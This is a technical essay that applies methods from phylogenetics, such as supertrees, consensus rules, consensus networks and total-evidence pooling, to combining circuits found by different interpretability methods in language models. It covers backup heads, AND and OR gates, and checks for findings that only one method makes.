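Some rather artificial methods meet all four conditions when every input covers every species, but no method can when coverage is partial. The proof uses 13 species and 26 sets of three, no two of which share more than one species. Each set can be grouped in three ways, so there are 3²⁶, or about 2.5 trillion, possible collections of inputs. Under the conditions, the supertree must contain every input, so each collection needs a different tree, but there are only about 316 billion fully resolved rooted trees for 13 species.

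Steel and Velasco conclude that the fourth condition is too strong, because adding a species should sometimes change how the others are grouped. For circuits, this means a researcher cannot settle the grouping of the heads first and then add the MLP blocks. In the example, the evidence about M is relevant to whether S1 and S2 belong together.

### Large inputs and unsupported groups

MRP counts columns, one for each group, so a method that finds many groups can outweigh one that finds few. Suppose method P examines M and four heads, H1 to H4, and finds three nested groups: {M, H1}, {M, H1, H2} and {M, H1, H2, H3}. Method Q examines only M, H1 and H4, and groups M with H4. Any tree that places M nearer to H4 than to H1 breaks up all three of P's groups, which adds at least three extra changes. A tree that agrees with P breaks up only Q's group, which adds one. Parsimony therefore favors P's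 tree, although each method gives only one placement for M.

Dividing each column's weight by the number of columns from that method does not remove the bias in general. It makes P and Q equal in the example, but if P also finds seven groups among unrelated components, each of its ten columns has a weight of 1/10, and its three columns about M lose to Q's single column by 0.3 to 1. Wilkinson, Thorley and colleagues explain in *Some Desiderata for Liberal Supertrees* that this correction fails because the bias depends on the size of the parts in conflict, not the size of the whole input.

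Bininda-Emonds and colleagues note that the bias would be appropriate if larger trees were more accurate. That assumption is hard to defend for circuits, because a method may return a larger circuit only because its threshold is looser. An alternative to parsimony is likelihood, which looks for the supertree that makes the inputs most probable. *Implementing and testing Bayesian and maximum-likelihood supertree methods in phylogenetics* reports no obvious size bias when two inputs of different sizes conflicted. The best supertrees shared no groups, so the method left the conflict unresolved.

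MRP can also produce groups that appear in none of the source trees. *A supertree approach to shorebird phylogeny* found 1,469 equally short trees. Their majority consensus had 255 groups, nine of which were absent from every source tree.

A new group is not always a mistake. For example, when BUILD combined X and Z, the new group {N1, N2, M} followed from their results. *Minority rule supertrees?* (Goloboff, 2005) describes more worrying cases, in which MRP returns groups that only a minority of the inputs support, or even groups that every input contradicts. Wilkinson and colleagues consider such groups unlikely to be accurate. Anyone who uses MRP on circuits should therefore check every group in the result against the original inputs and drop those without support.

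### Majority-rule supertrees

Cotton and Wilkinson tried to avoid these faults by extending majority rule to inputs that cover different species. They keep its aim of minimising disagreements with the inputs but remove from the supertree, before each comparison, whatever the input did not cover. They look for the tree T with the smallest value of

Σ d(T|Lᵢ, tᵢ)

where tᵢ is an input tree, Lᵢ is the set of species it covers, T|Lᵢ is the supertree with all other species removed, and d is the number of groups that appear in one of the two trees but not both. If several trees tie, their strict consensus is the majority-rule supertree.

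Another version instead adds the missing species to each input, wherever they make the inputs agree best. In one of Cotton and Wilkinson's examples, this raises a group's support from two of the three relevant trees to three out of four, because a tree with no information about the group now counts in its favour. For circuits, that would mean filling in each ? with a favourable guess, so removing the unexamined components is more honest.

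Majority-rule supertrees are conservative. For the five-component example, removing unexamined components gives a star, because the best trees again have no group in common. When Cotton and Wilkinson combined five trees of fruit flies, the supertree contained only one group of three species and the pair inside it. *Constructing majority-rule supertrees* compares the version that adds missing species with MRP on seven trees of seabirds. The majority-rule supertree had 66 groups, the MRP consensus had 75, and 63 were in both. Of the 12 groups that only MRP returned, seven were contradicted by as many input trees as supported them.

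### Counting only the methods that could judge a group

A simpler approach is to extend the idea of support from single units to groups. Steel and Velasco count an input as able to judge a group if it covers at least two members and one outsider. It supports the group if it places all the members it covers closer to one another than to any outsider it covers. For the example, this gives:

| Group | Methods able to judge it | Support |
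|---|---|---|
| {N1, N2} | X | 1/1 |
| {S1, S2} | X | 1/1 |
| {S1, M} | Y | 1/1 |
| {N1, M} | Y, Z | 1/2 |
| {N1, N2, M} | X, Y, Z | 2/3 |
| {S1, S2, M} | X, Y, Z | 2/3 |

Keeping every group with more than half of the relevant votes no longer gives a tree. {S1, S2} and {S1, M} both have full support, but they overlap and neither contains the other. The proof that any two majority clades can belong to the same tree relies on some input containing both, and here no method examined S1, S2 and M together.

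Steel and Velasco instead recommend the frequency-difference rule, which keeps a group only if it has more support than every group it conflicts with. The result is always a tree, because two conflicting groups cannot each have more support than the other. In the example, {N1, N2} has more support than {N1, M}, so the rule keeps the first and removes the second. It also removes {S1, S2} and {S1, M} because they tie, {N1, N2, M} because it has less support than {S1, M}, and {S1, S2, M} because it ties with {N1, N2, M}. Only {N1, N2} remains, as in the reduced consensus, but without searching through trees or deleting M. If Z had examined S1 instead of S2, the rule would have kept both of X's groups.

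A researcher should also give the number of methods behind each share of the votes. Here, the support of 1/1 for {N1, N2} rests on one method, and the support of 2/3 for {N1, N2, M} rests on three.

### When a circuit needs a supertree

For a claim about edges or single components, it is enough to measure each unit's support among the methods that examined it. Edges do not conflict the way clades do, so there are no conflicts for a supertree to resolve. A supertree also cannot repair a circuit that a vote has broken, because fitting groups onto a tree does not ensure that an AND gate keeps both its inputs.

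A supertree is worth considering only if the claim is about which components work together, the groups are nested, and no method examined all the components. The sets of components that the methods examined must also overlap enough. With only a few inputs, the frequency-difference rule is better because a reader can check every number behind it. MRP is more useful for dozens of overlapping circuits, as long as the researcher checks its groups against the inputs.

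Even then, it may be easier to fill the gaps. Someone with access to the model can often run a method on the components it missed, whereas a biologist may have no DNA from an extinct species. This is not always possible, because the original attribution graphs cannot show influences on attention patterns, and a published circuit may come from a model or program that is no longer available. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest guiding further research by using supertrees to find where inputs overlap too little to be combined. In the example, no method examined S1, S2 and M together, so running Y or Z on those three components would be a better next step than building a more elaborate supertree.

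## Mechanisms that only one method finds

Most of the rules described so far favour whatever several methods find, so they usually drop any part of a mechanism that only one method can detect, even if that part is real. In the toy network, only the noising methods (M1, M2 and M3) found a1 and a2, the two edges of the AND gate. But noising methods were also the only ones to select the false edge s, so a researcher needs some way to tell real edges from false ones in such cases.

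### The odds under each rule

Suppose five methods search a model that contains a kind of edge only the first method detects well. The first selects a real edge of this kind with probability 0.9, and each of the other four with probability 0.05. All five have a specificity of 0.98, so each wrongly selects 2% of the irrelevant edges, and they err independently. A real edge of this kind then survives with these probabilities:

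intersection: 0.9 · 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006

majority: 0.9 · 0.0140 + 0.1 · 0.0005 ≈ 0.013

union: 1 − 0.1 · 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.92

The majority figure is the probability that the first method and at least two others select the edge, plus the probability that the first method misses it and at least three others select it. For irrelevant edges, the same calculation uses a selection probability of 0.02 for every method. The table also covers the other rules, for a model with 32,000 irrelevant edges.

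| Rule | Chance of keeping the real edge | False edges kept | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.0006% | 0.0001 | Anything that even one method misses |
| Majority | 1.3% | 2.5 | Anything that only one or two methods can detect |
| Log-odds vote with one overall sensitivity per method | 1.3% | 2.5 | The same as majority |
| Vote weighted by family, more than half | 17% | 50 | Most findings without a second vote |
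| Vote weighted by family, at least half | 90% | 640 | Any check on the first method's errors |
| Supertree-style support, other four marked ? | 90% | 640 | Any check on the first method's errors |
| Union | 92% | 3,100 | Any check on any method's errors |

The log-odds row assumes that 2% of all edges are real and that each method finds 80% of the real edges overall. Under these assumptions, an edge needs three votes. In the family rows, the first method has half the vote and the other four share the rest. The supertree row applies only if the other four methods never examined the edge. If they examined and rejected it, its support is 1/5 and it is excluded.

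Averaging scores causes a similar problem. If the other four methods score the edge near zero, its average is about a fifth of the first method's score, so the edge is kept only if that score is more than about five times the cut-off.

None of these rules reliably keeps the real edge without also keeping hundreds of false ones. If the model has 50 real edges of this kind, the first method selects about 45 of them along with 640 irrelevant edges. Its selections are therefore candidates for further tests, which a vote cannot replace.

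### When silence is evidence

When a method examines an edge but does not select it, how much this counts against the edge depends on how likely the method was to select the edge if it were real.

Take an edge that one method selects and three do not. Suppose that 2% of edges are real, and that the selecting method has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. By the log-odds formula, its selection multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.02 = 45, which raises the probability that the edge is real from 2% to 48%. Each silent method with sensitivity s and the same specificity then multiplies the odds by

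(1 − s)/0.98

| Sensitivity of the three silent methods | Factor for each | Probability that the edge is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 46% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 48% |

The votes are the same in every row, but the edge is almost certainly false in the first row and about as likely to be real as not in the last two. In the last row, the methods that didn't select the edge select real edges of this kind no more often than irrelevant ones, so their 0 in the vote table gives the same information as a "?".

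Researchers therefore need to estimate each method's sensitivity separately for each type of mechanism. A noising method may find 80% of all real edges but almost none of those that feed OR gates. If a researcher used a sensitivity of 0.8 for the three methods that did not report an edge, when the right figure for that kind of edge was 0.05, the probability would be 0.8% instead of 46%.

The share of real edges needs the same adjustment, but this one lowers the probability. The 46% assumes that 2% of edges are real *and* of the kind that the other methods miss. If only 50 edges in 32,000 meet both conditions, the probability falls to about 6%. Most findings of this sort may therefore be false, even when there is a good reason why the other methods would miss them.

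The gate analysis gives starting values for the sensitivities, assuming an ideal search. For an edge into an OR gate with n inputs, the sensitivity is 0 for a gradient method that uses noising, 1/n for a greedy search or a learned mask that uses noising, and 1 for any of them with denoising. For an AND gate, the noising and denoising values are swapped. Real searches fall short of these values. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that Edge Pruning returned few AND or OR edges, even when they combined both patching directions. They attribute this to the method scoring edges one by one. If a gate with two inputs contributes 0.8 to the output, each edge counts for only 0.4, and the method may prune both. Planting each type of gate in small models and counting each method's misses by type would give better estimates.

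### Why a real part can go undetected

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument for keeping a finding that other methods miss. It proves that, in the intact model, a dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score that depends only on those three measurements can distinguish the two.

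A simple case shows how this happens. Let the output be

p + b − p·b

with p and b both equal to 1 on the clean prompt. The output is 1. Removing b leaves it at 1, and its slope with respect to b is 1 − p = 0. An irrelevant component with an activation of 1 has the same slope and the same lack of effect. But once p is gone the output equals b, and removing b as well brings it down to 0. (The formula is an OR gate written as arithmetic.) The proof does not cover denoising, which starts from a corrupted run in which p is already missing.

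The problem also arises in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight documented backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The researchers then tested how well scores from the intact model separate these backups from the other heads. The AUROC was 0.58 for EAP-IG, 0.60 for removing heads one at a time and 0.67 for the best gradient method, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If EAP-IG does not select a backup head, that is very weak evidence against the head's role in the circuit.

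### The case for distrust

Bayat Makou and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt findings that do not recur. They studied edges that ACDC selected under only one of five input conditions. These edges scored 0% when run alone, and most did not reappear in new runs. A two-input OR gate would not explain how rarely the edges reappeared. ACDC would keep each input about half the time, so about 14% of the inputs found in at least one of three runs would be found in all three, whereas the observed figure was about 1%.

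Adding these edges to the shared core raised accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the edges' own condition, depending on the model. The small advantage on their own condition disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros, although the larger models' circuits barely worked in that test.

This test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. In the small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, where their average gain was −6% of the gain on their own rule.

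The results are better evidence against a separate mechanism for each condition than against the usefulness of the edges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, far less than adding edges from the circuits did. The circuit edges were evidently useful, though they probably included more than the ones found once. Bayat Makou and colleagues also state that their comparison of repeated runs does not show that each unstable edge is irrelevant in its original circuit.

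The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they concern methods that miss an edge for different reasons. The number of methods that miss an edge matters less than whether they could have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues' votes all come from ACDC runs with the same patching direction and threshold, so a run that omitted an edge had much the same chance of detecting it as the run that selected it. That puts most of these edges near the top of the table on silence. An OR gate that a denoising method finds and four noising methods miss belongs near the bottom.

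Some apparent noise may also come from gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared circuits from 30 random seeds, with and without combining the two patching directions. When they combined the directions for 1,000-edge circuits on IOI, two circuits differed on about 22 fewer edges on average with ACDC and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning. Averaging may explain part of the reduction for Edge Pruning, because the researchers combined its directions by averaging two masks, which would make the circuits vary less even if gates played no part.

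### How to follow up a single-method finding

Five checks can separate most real findings from false ones. The first costs almost nothing, and the others need new runs of the model.

**1. Could the other methods have found the mechanism?** The vote table shows whether they examined the edge and in which direction they patched. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also describe two kinds of real effect that attribution patching, the gradient estimate behind EAP, misses. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, so small changes to its query or key have almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero. The other occurs when large positive and negative effects cancel out.

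A researcher can estimate how much a search has missed by setting aside the high-scoring components and patching random subsets of the rest. If an important component remains, patching the subsets that contain it will tend to have large effects. When each subset contains half of the remaining components, about a quarter of the subsets will include both inputs of any given OR gate, so the check can also reveal gates that single patches miss.

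**2. The search can be rerun in the other patching direction.** According to the gate analysis, an edge found in only one direction may feed an AND or an OR gate, but a large additive effect that only one method reports is suspicious. Faithfulness, or how well the circuit performs alone, is a poor test here. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that circuits combining both directions were about as faithful as circuits from noising alone, but removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing the noising circuits.

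**3. Remove the edge and its suspected partners singly and in pairs.** For two edges u and v, the useful quantity is the interaction:

effect of removing both − effect of removing u − effect of removing v

For the simple gates with inputs of 0 and 1, this is −1 for an AND gate, +1 for an OR gate and 0 for an additive gate. Testing every pair in a model would be far too slow, but a single finding has few possible partners. For example, a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small reads from 131 earlier outputs, including the embedded text.

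Backups may need a larger removal, because several components can share the work. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, starts from a set S of components that the researcher already believes to be important. It gives every other component u the score

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

where size is a weighted measure of how far the output logits move. When S was the three name movers, the score ranked the documented backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Average precision, a stricter measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking, was only 0.56, so the top places also held heads that are not documented backups.

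A high score shows that u matters more after the removal, but not that u makes up for the loss. To test whether it does, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight top-scoring heads at their original outputs, so that the removal could not change them. The logit difference fell by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. Evidence beyond IOI is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, the score agreed in direction with repair measured this way, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

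A component that seems to wake up after a removal may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal in an important neuron or pair of neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. Their dose λ is 1 for the clean signal, 0 for a neutral midpoint and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. For most of the later units they tested, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

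contribution = constant + γλ

A unit with a negative γ is called a counterweight. It opposes the signal in the intact model, and deleting the signal only removes that opposition. Across four language models, 68 of 81 units had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

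Comparing a model only with and without its main component cannot show whether a second component always counteracts the main one or is a backup that becomes active when the main one fails. Researchers should therefore weaken the main component in steps. If the second component's effect changes steadily, it probably counteracts the main one throughout. If its effect stays flat and then rises, that suggests a backup. Either kind may belong in the circuit, but the claim should correctly describe what the component does.

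**4. A second search on fresh prompts can test the edge.** If false selections vary independently from one set of prompts to the next, a second selection multiplies the odds by another 45, raising the 46% from the earlier example to 97%, or the 6% to 74%. If the method doesn't select the edge again, the 46% falls to 8%. The fresh prompts need new templates and a new way of corrupting them, because the method would still select the false edge s on any resampling of the old ones.

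**5. Comparing the edge with matched random edges.** Removing almost anything from a network has some effect, so the edge's effect needs a suitable comparison. Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would expose the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in output and depth in the network. With these sets removed, the AUROC for finding the backups was 0.40, worse than guessing. Matching random edges only in number makes the test easier to pass, because most edges in a model do very little.

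The next table shows the pattern of results that suggests an artefact. No single row is decisive, because a method can miss a real edge on fresh prompts, and a flawed data set can make a false edge recur.

| Check | Real part that other methods miss | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Silent methods | Have a known blind spot for this kind of edge | Could have detected it |
| Other direction | Changes in the way the gate predicts | Has no clear effect |
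| Removal in pairs | Interacts with particular partners | Adds nothing to the partner's effect |
| Fresh prompts | The method selects it again | Usually disappears |
| Matched random edges | Has a clearly larger effect | Has about the same effect |

In the toy network, for example, only noising methods find the edges a1 and s. Restoring a1 alone in a corrupted run does nothing, but restoring a1 and a2 together raises the output from 0 to 1, as expected for an AND gate. Restoring s has no effect on the behaviour, alone or with any other edge. On properly designed prompts, the noising methods would still select a1 but not s.

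### Consensus networks

Some findings will remain uncertain after all five checks, and a single circuit has to either include or omit them. In biology, *Consensus networks* (Holland and Moulton, 2003) keeps similar conflicts between evolutionary trees visible by displaying every split that appears in more than a chosen share of the trees, even if some splits contradict one another.

If roots are ignored, two of the three ape trees from the earlier example separate humans and chimpanzees from gorillas and orangutans. The third separates chimpanzees and gorillas from humans and orangutans. No tree can contain both splits, so a majority-rule tree shows only the first. A consensus network with a threshold of 25% is a rectangle with one species at each corner, in the order human, chimpanzee, gorilla, orangutan. Cutting one pair of parallel sides gives the first split, and cutting the other pair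 gives the second. The first pair can have length 2 and the second length 1, to show how many trees support each split.

The threshold limits how complicated the drawing can become. If k splits each appear in more than 1/k of the trees, their counts add up to more than the number of trees, so at least one tree contains two of them, and those two must be compatible. At a threshold of one half, no two splits can conflict, so the result is a tree. At one third, two splits can conflict, but three cannot all conflict with one another.

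Networks with lower thresholds soon become hard to read. In *Visualizing incompatibilities in phylogenetic trees using consensus outlines*, Huson and Cetinkaya (2023) combined 78 gene trees of water lilies and related plants. The majority tree had 28 edges, the network at a 20% threshold had 41, and the network at 5% had 843. The majority tree already retained 94.9% of the branch weight in the original trees, and the 815 extra edges in the largest network raised that only to 98.0%.

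Those extra edges can still matter. In a second example, Huson and Cetinkaya compared languages of Papua New Guinea. The majority tree placed Maranomu with the Maria languages. A network of all the splits also showed some support, missing from the majority tree, for placing it with the Doromu languages.

The closest precedent for combining discovery methods is a study of placental mammals by Holland, Delsuc and Moulton (2005), who used a consensus network to show where two statistical methods supported different groupings. Solís-Lemus (2026), in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*, points out that such a network cannot distinguish interbreeding between species from other processes that make gene trees disagree. Similarly, a record that only one of five circuit methods found an edge does not show whether the other four could not detect it or the method that found it was wrong.

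### A claim in tiers

For circuits, the equivalent of a consensus network is a claim divided into tiers, like those in *CIRCUS*. *CIRCUS* rejects edges that get less than half of the votes. This rule is more reasonable when the votes come from different settings of one method, which share the same blind spots, than when they come from different methods. With five methods, it would reject every finding that only one or two of them made. The tiers below therefore use the follow-up results as well as the votes. They are a proposal, not a published scheme.

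| Tier | Requirement | Toy edges |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Most of the methods that could detect it found it, and they include both patching directions | d1, d2, o1, o2 |
| Confirmed | Only one method or family found it, a blind spot explains the silence of the others, and it passed the checks | a1, a2 |
| Unresolved | Only one method or family found it, and the checks are incomplete or mixed | None |
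| Rejected | It failed the checks | s |

The tiers rank edges by the strength of the evidence for them, not by importance. With only the agreed edges, the toy circuit outputs 1. Adding the confirmed edges raises the output to the full 2, so the second tier is as much a part of the mechanism as the first.

Unlike splits, edges never exclude one another, so the claim can simply list them. Groups of components can conflict, and when they do, the claim should give both versions with the support for each. In the supertree example, one method grouped the MLP block M with an S-inhibition head and another grouped it with a name mover. The strict consensus left out both placements, but a consensus network would show them.

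The unresolved tier can become as unmanageable as the network at 5%. A single method with a specificity of 0.98 would add several hundred false edges. Researchers can keep the tier small by following up the largest effects first and prioritizing the kinds of edges that the other methods are known to miss. They should also report how many edges they left unchecked, because an unchecked edge has not failed any test.

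## Pooling the evidence before drawing a circuit

Even a claim in tiers is built from finished circuits, after each method has discarded its weak evidence. Suppose five methods each estimate an edge's effect at 1.5 standard errors above zero, and each requires 2 standard errors to select an edge. All five leave the edge out, so its support is 0/5 and no voting rule, including a union, can restore it. But if the five errors are independent and equally large, the average of the estimates is 1.5 · √5 ≈ 3.4 of its own standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence of a real effect.

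The gain depends on the errors being independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average is 1.9 standard errors above zero, just short of the cut-off.

Averaging the scores of several methods, as Mondorf and colleagues did, is a simple way to pool evidence. A researcher can go further and run a single search that uses all the measurements at every step.

### The case for total evidence

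Biologists have argued about the same choice since the 1980s. Their evidence consists of characters, which are inherited traits such as the shape of a tooth or the letter at one position in a gene. In 1989 Arnold Kluge argued for pooling all of them under the name "total evidence". Quinn (2019), in *Diagnosing Discordance*, traces the debate that followed. The argument goes like this:

1. Confidence in a hypothesis should rest on all the relevant evidence available. Kluge took this principle from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.
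2. The characters are the evidence about ancestry. A tree is a conclusion that someone has drawn from them.
3. A consensus method combines conclusions, so it never weighs all the characters against one another.
4. Dividing the characters into separate sets therefore needs a justification, and Kluge thought there was none.
5. Biologists should put all the characters in one table and look for the tree that needs the fewest changes.

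*Against Consensus* (Barrett, Donoghue and Sober, 1991) argues against consensus trees because, in Bryant's summary, the strict consensus of the separate trees is not the most parsimonious tree for the combined data.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two data sets contain seven characters each. Each character is a trait that two of the three African apes share and orangutans lack.

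| Apes that share the trait | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Chimpanzee and gorilla | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Human and gorilla | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A trait needs one change on a tree that groups the two apes sharing it and two changes on any other tree. The best tree for the first data set therefore groups chimpanzees with gorillas, and the best tree for the second groups humans with gorillas. The strict and majority consensus trees are both stars. However, the best tree for the pooled data groups humans with chimpanzees, which neither separate tree did. It needs 22 changes, while either alternative needs 24. Supporters of pooling call this hidden support because it appears only in the combined data.

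Bryant replies that the two procedures have different aims. Someone who only wants the fewest changes overall should use a method designed for that, but a consensus tree is good for showing where two data sets agree or conflict. Similarly, a vote table for circuits shows which methods missed an edge, a detail that a pooled score leaves out.

### Reasons to keep data apart

Premise 4 is the weakest step. Lecointre and Deleporte (2005) point out in *Total evidence requires exclusion of phylogenetically misleading data* that Carnap's principle covers all relevant knowledge and prescribes no procedure. If biologists know that some of their data are misleading, that knowledge is part of the total evidence, and it counts against pooling those data with the rest.

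In one of their examples, a gene has an unusually high share of the DNA letters G and C in several unrelated species. The tree for that gene then groups those species together, apparently with strong support, while other genes show no sign of the group. A researcher who had pooled all the genes from the start could not have traced the error to that gene.

Hidden support has the same weakness. Quinn argues that the calculation cannot show whether a true signal has emerged from misleading data sets or a false signal has emerged from sound ones. In the ape example, the six characters shared by humans and chimpanzees could reflect common ancestry or a bias in both data sets, and the totals would be the same either way. More data would not necessarily help, because Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that in some cases parsimony gives the wrong tree with growing confidence as data accumulate.

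Lecointre and Deleporte propose a compromise in five steps:

1. Analyse each data set separately.
2. Test whether the data sets conflict by more than chance, and find out which ones cause the conflict.
3. Replace data that are probably misleading with question marks.
4. Analyse everything that remains together.
5. Check how often each group in the result appeared in the separate analyses.

Applied to the toy network, this would turn the entries for M1 and M3 into question marks, because both methods used the same flawed prompts. The remaining methods, M2 and M4, together found all six true edges, and neither selected the false edge s.

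The third step is also where the procedure could go wrong. Lecointre and Deleporte assume that misleading data are in the minority. But in the toy network, M4, the only method that patches in the denoising direction, conflicts most with the others. A researcher who treated conflict as a sign of error would exclude M4 and lose half of the OR gate. Researchers need an independent reason to distrust a result, such as a fault in the prompts.

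### When every input tree is correct

Trees can also conflict even when all of them are correct. Biologists distinguish a species tree, which shows how populations split, from a gene tree, which shows how copies of one gene descend from one another. When two splits happen in quick succession, several versions of a gene can survive from before the first split until after the second, and which species end up with the most closely related versions depends partly on chance. Because of this process, called incomplete lineage sorting, an accurate gene tree may group chimpanzees with gorillas even though humans and chimpanzees separated last.

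Degnan, DeGiorgio and colleagues (2009), in *Properties of Consensus Methods for Inferring Species Trees from Gene Trees*, worked out what consensus rules do with such trees. For three species, the chance that a gene tree matches the species tree is

1 − (2/3)e⁻ᵀ

where T is the time between the two splits, measured in generations divided by the effective population size (or by twice that size for species that carry two copies of each gene). The two wrong trees share the remaining probability equally. At T = 0.1, the right tree has a probability of 39.7% and each wrong one has 30.2%. The right tree is still the most common, but it falls short of a majority. It reaches one only if T is above about 0.288.

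The next table shows what each rule returns as the number of genes grows without limit.

| Rule | Result with very many genes |
|---|---|
| Strict or loose consensus | A star, because every possible gene tree eventually appears and can veto a group |
| Majority rule | No false groups, but some true groups may stay missing |
| Extended majority rule | The right tree in many cases, but a wrong one in others |
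| R* consensus | Always the species tree |

R* consensus is the only rule here that always succeeds. For each set of three species, it finds the pair that the most gene trees group together. It then keeps a group only if every pair inside it is the most common pair in the set formed by adding any one species from outside. The proof depends on the true pair always being the most common one for any three species.

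The extended majority rule can mislead because, after accepting the groups found in most trees, it goes on to add less common ones. For example, if a species tree joins humans and chimpanzees first, then gorillas, then orangutans, with only 0.05 units of time between successive splits, the pair {human, chimpanzee} appears in 27.5% of gene trees, {gorilla, orangutan} in 21.2% and {human, chimpanzee, gorilla} in 20.1%. The rule accepts the first pair and then the second, which rules out the true group of three. Adding more genes makes this wrong result more certain. Degnan and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every species tree with five or more species, but with four species only for a fairly small range of branch lengths.

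R* consensus needs a lot of data. With both intervals at 0.1, it was most likely to return a star tree for up to 11 genes, and at 25 genes it returned an incomplete tree more often than the correct one. Pooling all the gene sequences and inferring one tree doesn't solve this problem either. Degnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which that approach gave misleading results under these conditions.

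These theorems assume that the gene trees are correct and independent and differ only because of incomplete lineage sorting. They do not transfer to circuits, where the most common answer among discovery methods may be wrong. For example, noising methods that test one edge at a time will all miss the same OR gates. But conflicting circuits, like conflicting gene trees, can all be correct. Circuits for two sentence templates may differ because the model handles the templates differently, as Wu and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement.

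Combining two mechanisms in a language model into a single circuit could produce a mixture that describes neither, because the mechanisms may not share an underlying structure the way gene trees share a species tree. Torquet and colleagues address a similar problem in biology by clustering similar trees and building one consensus tree for each cluster. For circuits, a researcher could cluster the results by overlap, check whether the circuits in a cluster work on one another's prompts, and pool evidence only within that cluster.

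### Searching in both directions at once

Noising and denoising are good candidates for pooling, because they can use the same prompts and edges and each detects gates that the other misses. Chen, Yang and colleagues combine them in one objective. Let G(x) be the full model's output on prompt x. Let C(x, x′) be the output on x when every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from x′ instead. With x as the clean prompt and x′ as the corrupted one, the search looks for the circuit of limited size that minimises

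D(G(x) ‖ C(x, x′)) + D(G(x′) ‖ C(x′, x))

where D is the KL divergence, averaged over the prompts. The first term is the usual noising objective, which requires the circuit to produce the clean output while the rest of the model is corrupted. The second term requires the output to stay corrupted while everything outside the circuit is clean.

The second term makes the search include both inputs of an OR gate, o1 and o2. If either is left out of the circuit, it keeps its clean value and turns the gate on, so the output no longer matches the corrupted run. On the toy network with sound prompts, the joint objective therefore selects exactly the six true edges.

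The union of M2 and M4 would give the same six edges, so the toy network does not show why a joint search should be better than combining two finished circuits. The advantage is that a joint search can keep weak edges that separate searches would both delete. The joint version of ACDC deletes an edge only if doing so raises the sum of the two divergences by less than the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.1 and deleting an edge raises each divergence by 0.06. Separate searches would both delete the edge, but the joint search keeps it because the total is 0.12.

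The sum also counts additive edges twice, because they have an effect in both directions, but counts edges that feed an AND or OR gate only once. If the circuit has a fixed size, additive edges may displace equally important edges that feed gates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared joint and noising-only circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task in which the model must choose a pronoun such as "themselves". The joint circuits were more complete, since removing them did more damage, and the difference was largest for EAP. Part of this improvement follows from the objective, because its second term is close to a test of what happens when the circuit is removed.

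The joint search also made circuits from different random seeds more alike. On IOI, the number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 2–3% of the circuit's size for ACDC and 8–10% for Edge Pruning. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute the larger reductions in larger circuits to the greater number of OR gates. However, the reduction hardly changes relative to circuit size, so its growth is not good evidence about gates. They don't report how many edges differed originally, so it is unclear how much of the variation disappeared.

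Faithfulness stayed about the same for ACDC and Edge Pruning and improved clearly for EAP. The gate analysis predicts this, because one edge of an OR gate is enough for faithfulness and only EAP missed both edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that the joint circuits are better without a gain in faithfulness.

Only the ACDC version is a fully joint search, because each deletion depends on both directions. The EAP version adds two scores that could be computed separately. The Edge Pruning version trains one mask for each direction and averages the two, because training on both terms at once can make the gradients interfere. The EAP and Edge Pruning results are therefore evidence for combining scores before the cut-off, which is a weaker form of pooling.

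### Running one method after another

Researchers can also combine methods in sequence, using a fast method to narrow the search for a slow one. On a Python documentation-completion task, Syed and colleagues ran EAP and then ran ACDC on the remaining edges. The combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. EAP overestimated the effect of patching by a factor of about two on this task, and ACDC can correct overestimates because it measures each effect directly.

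In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) ran EAP and then Edge Pruning. They tested the combination on IOI in GPT-2 small, with circuits that left out about 94% of the edges, and measured accuracy against the hand-found circuit.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
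| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | Not given | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid did almost as well as Edge Pruning in 46% less time, so it saves computation but does not find a better circuit.

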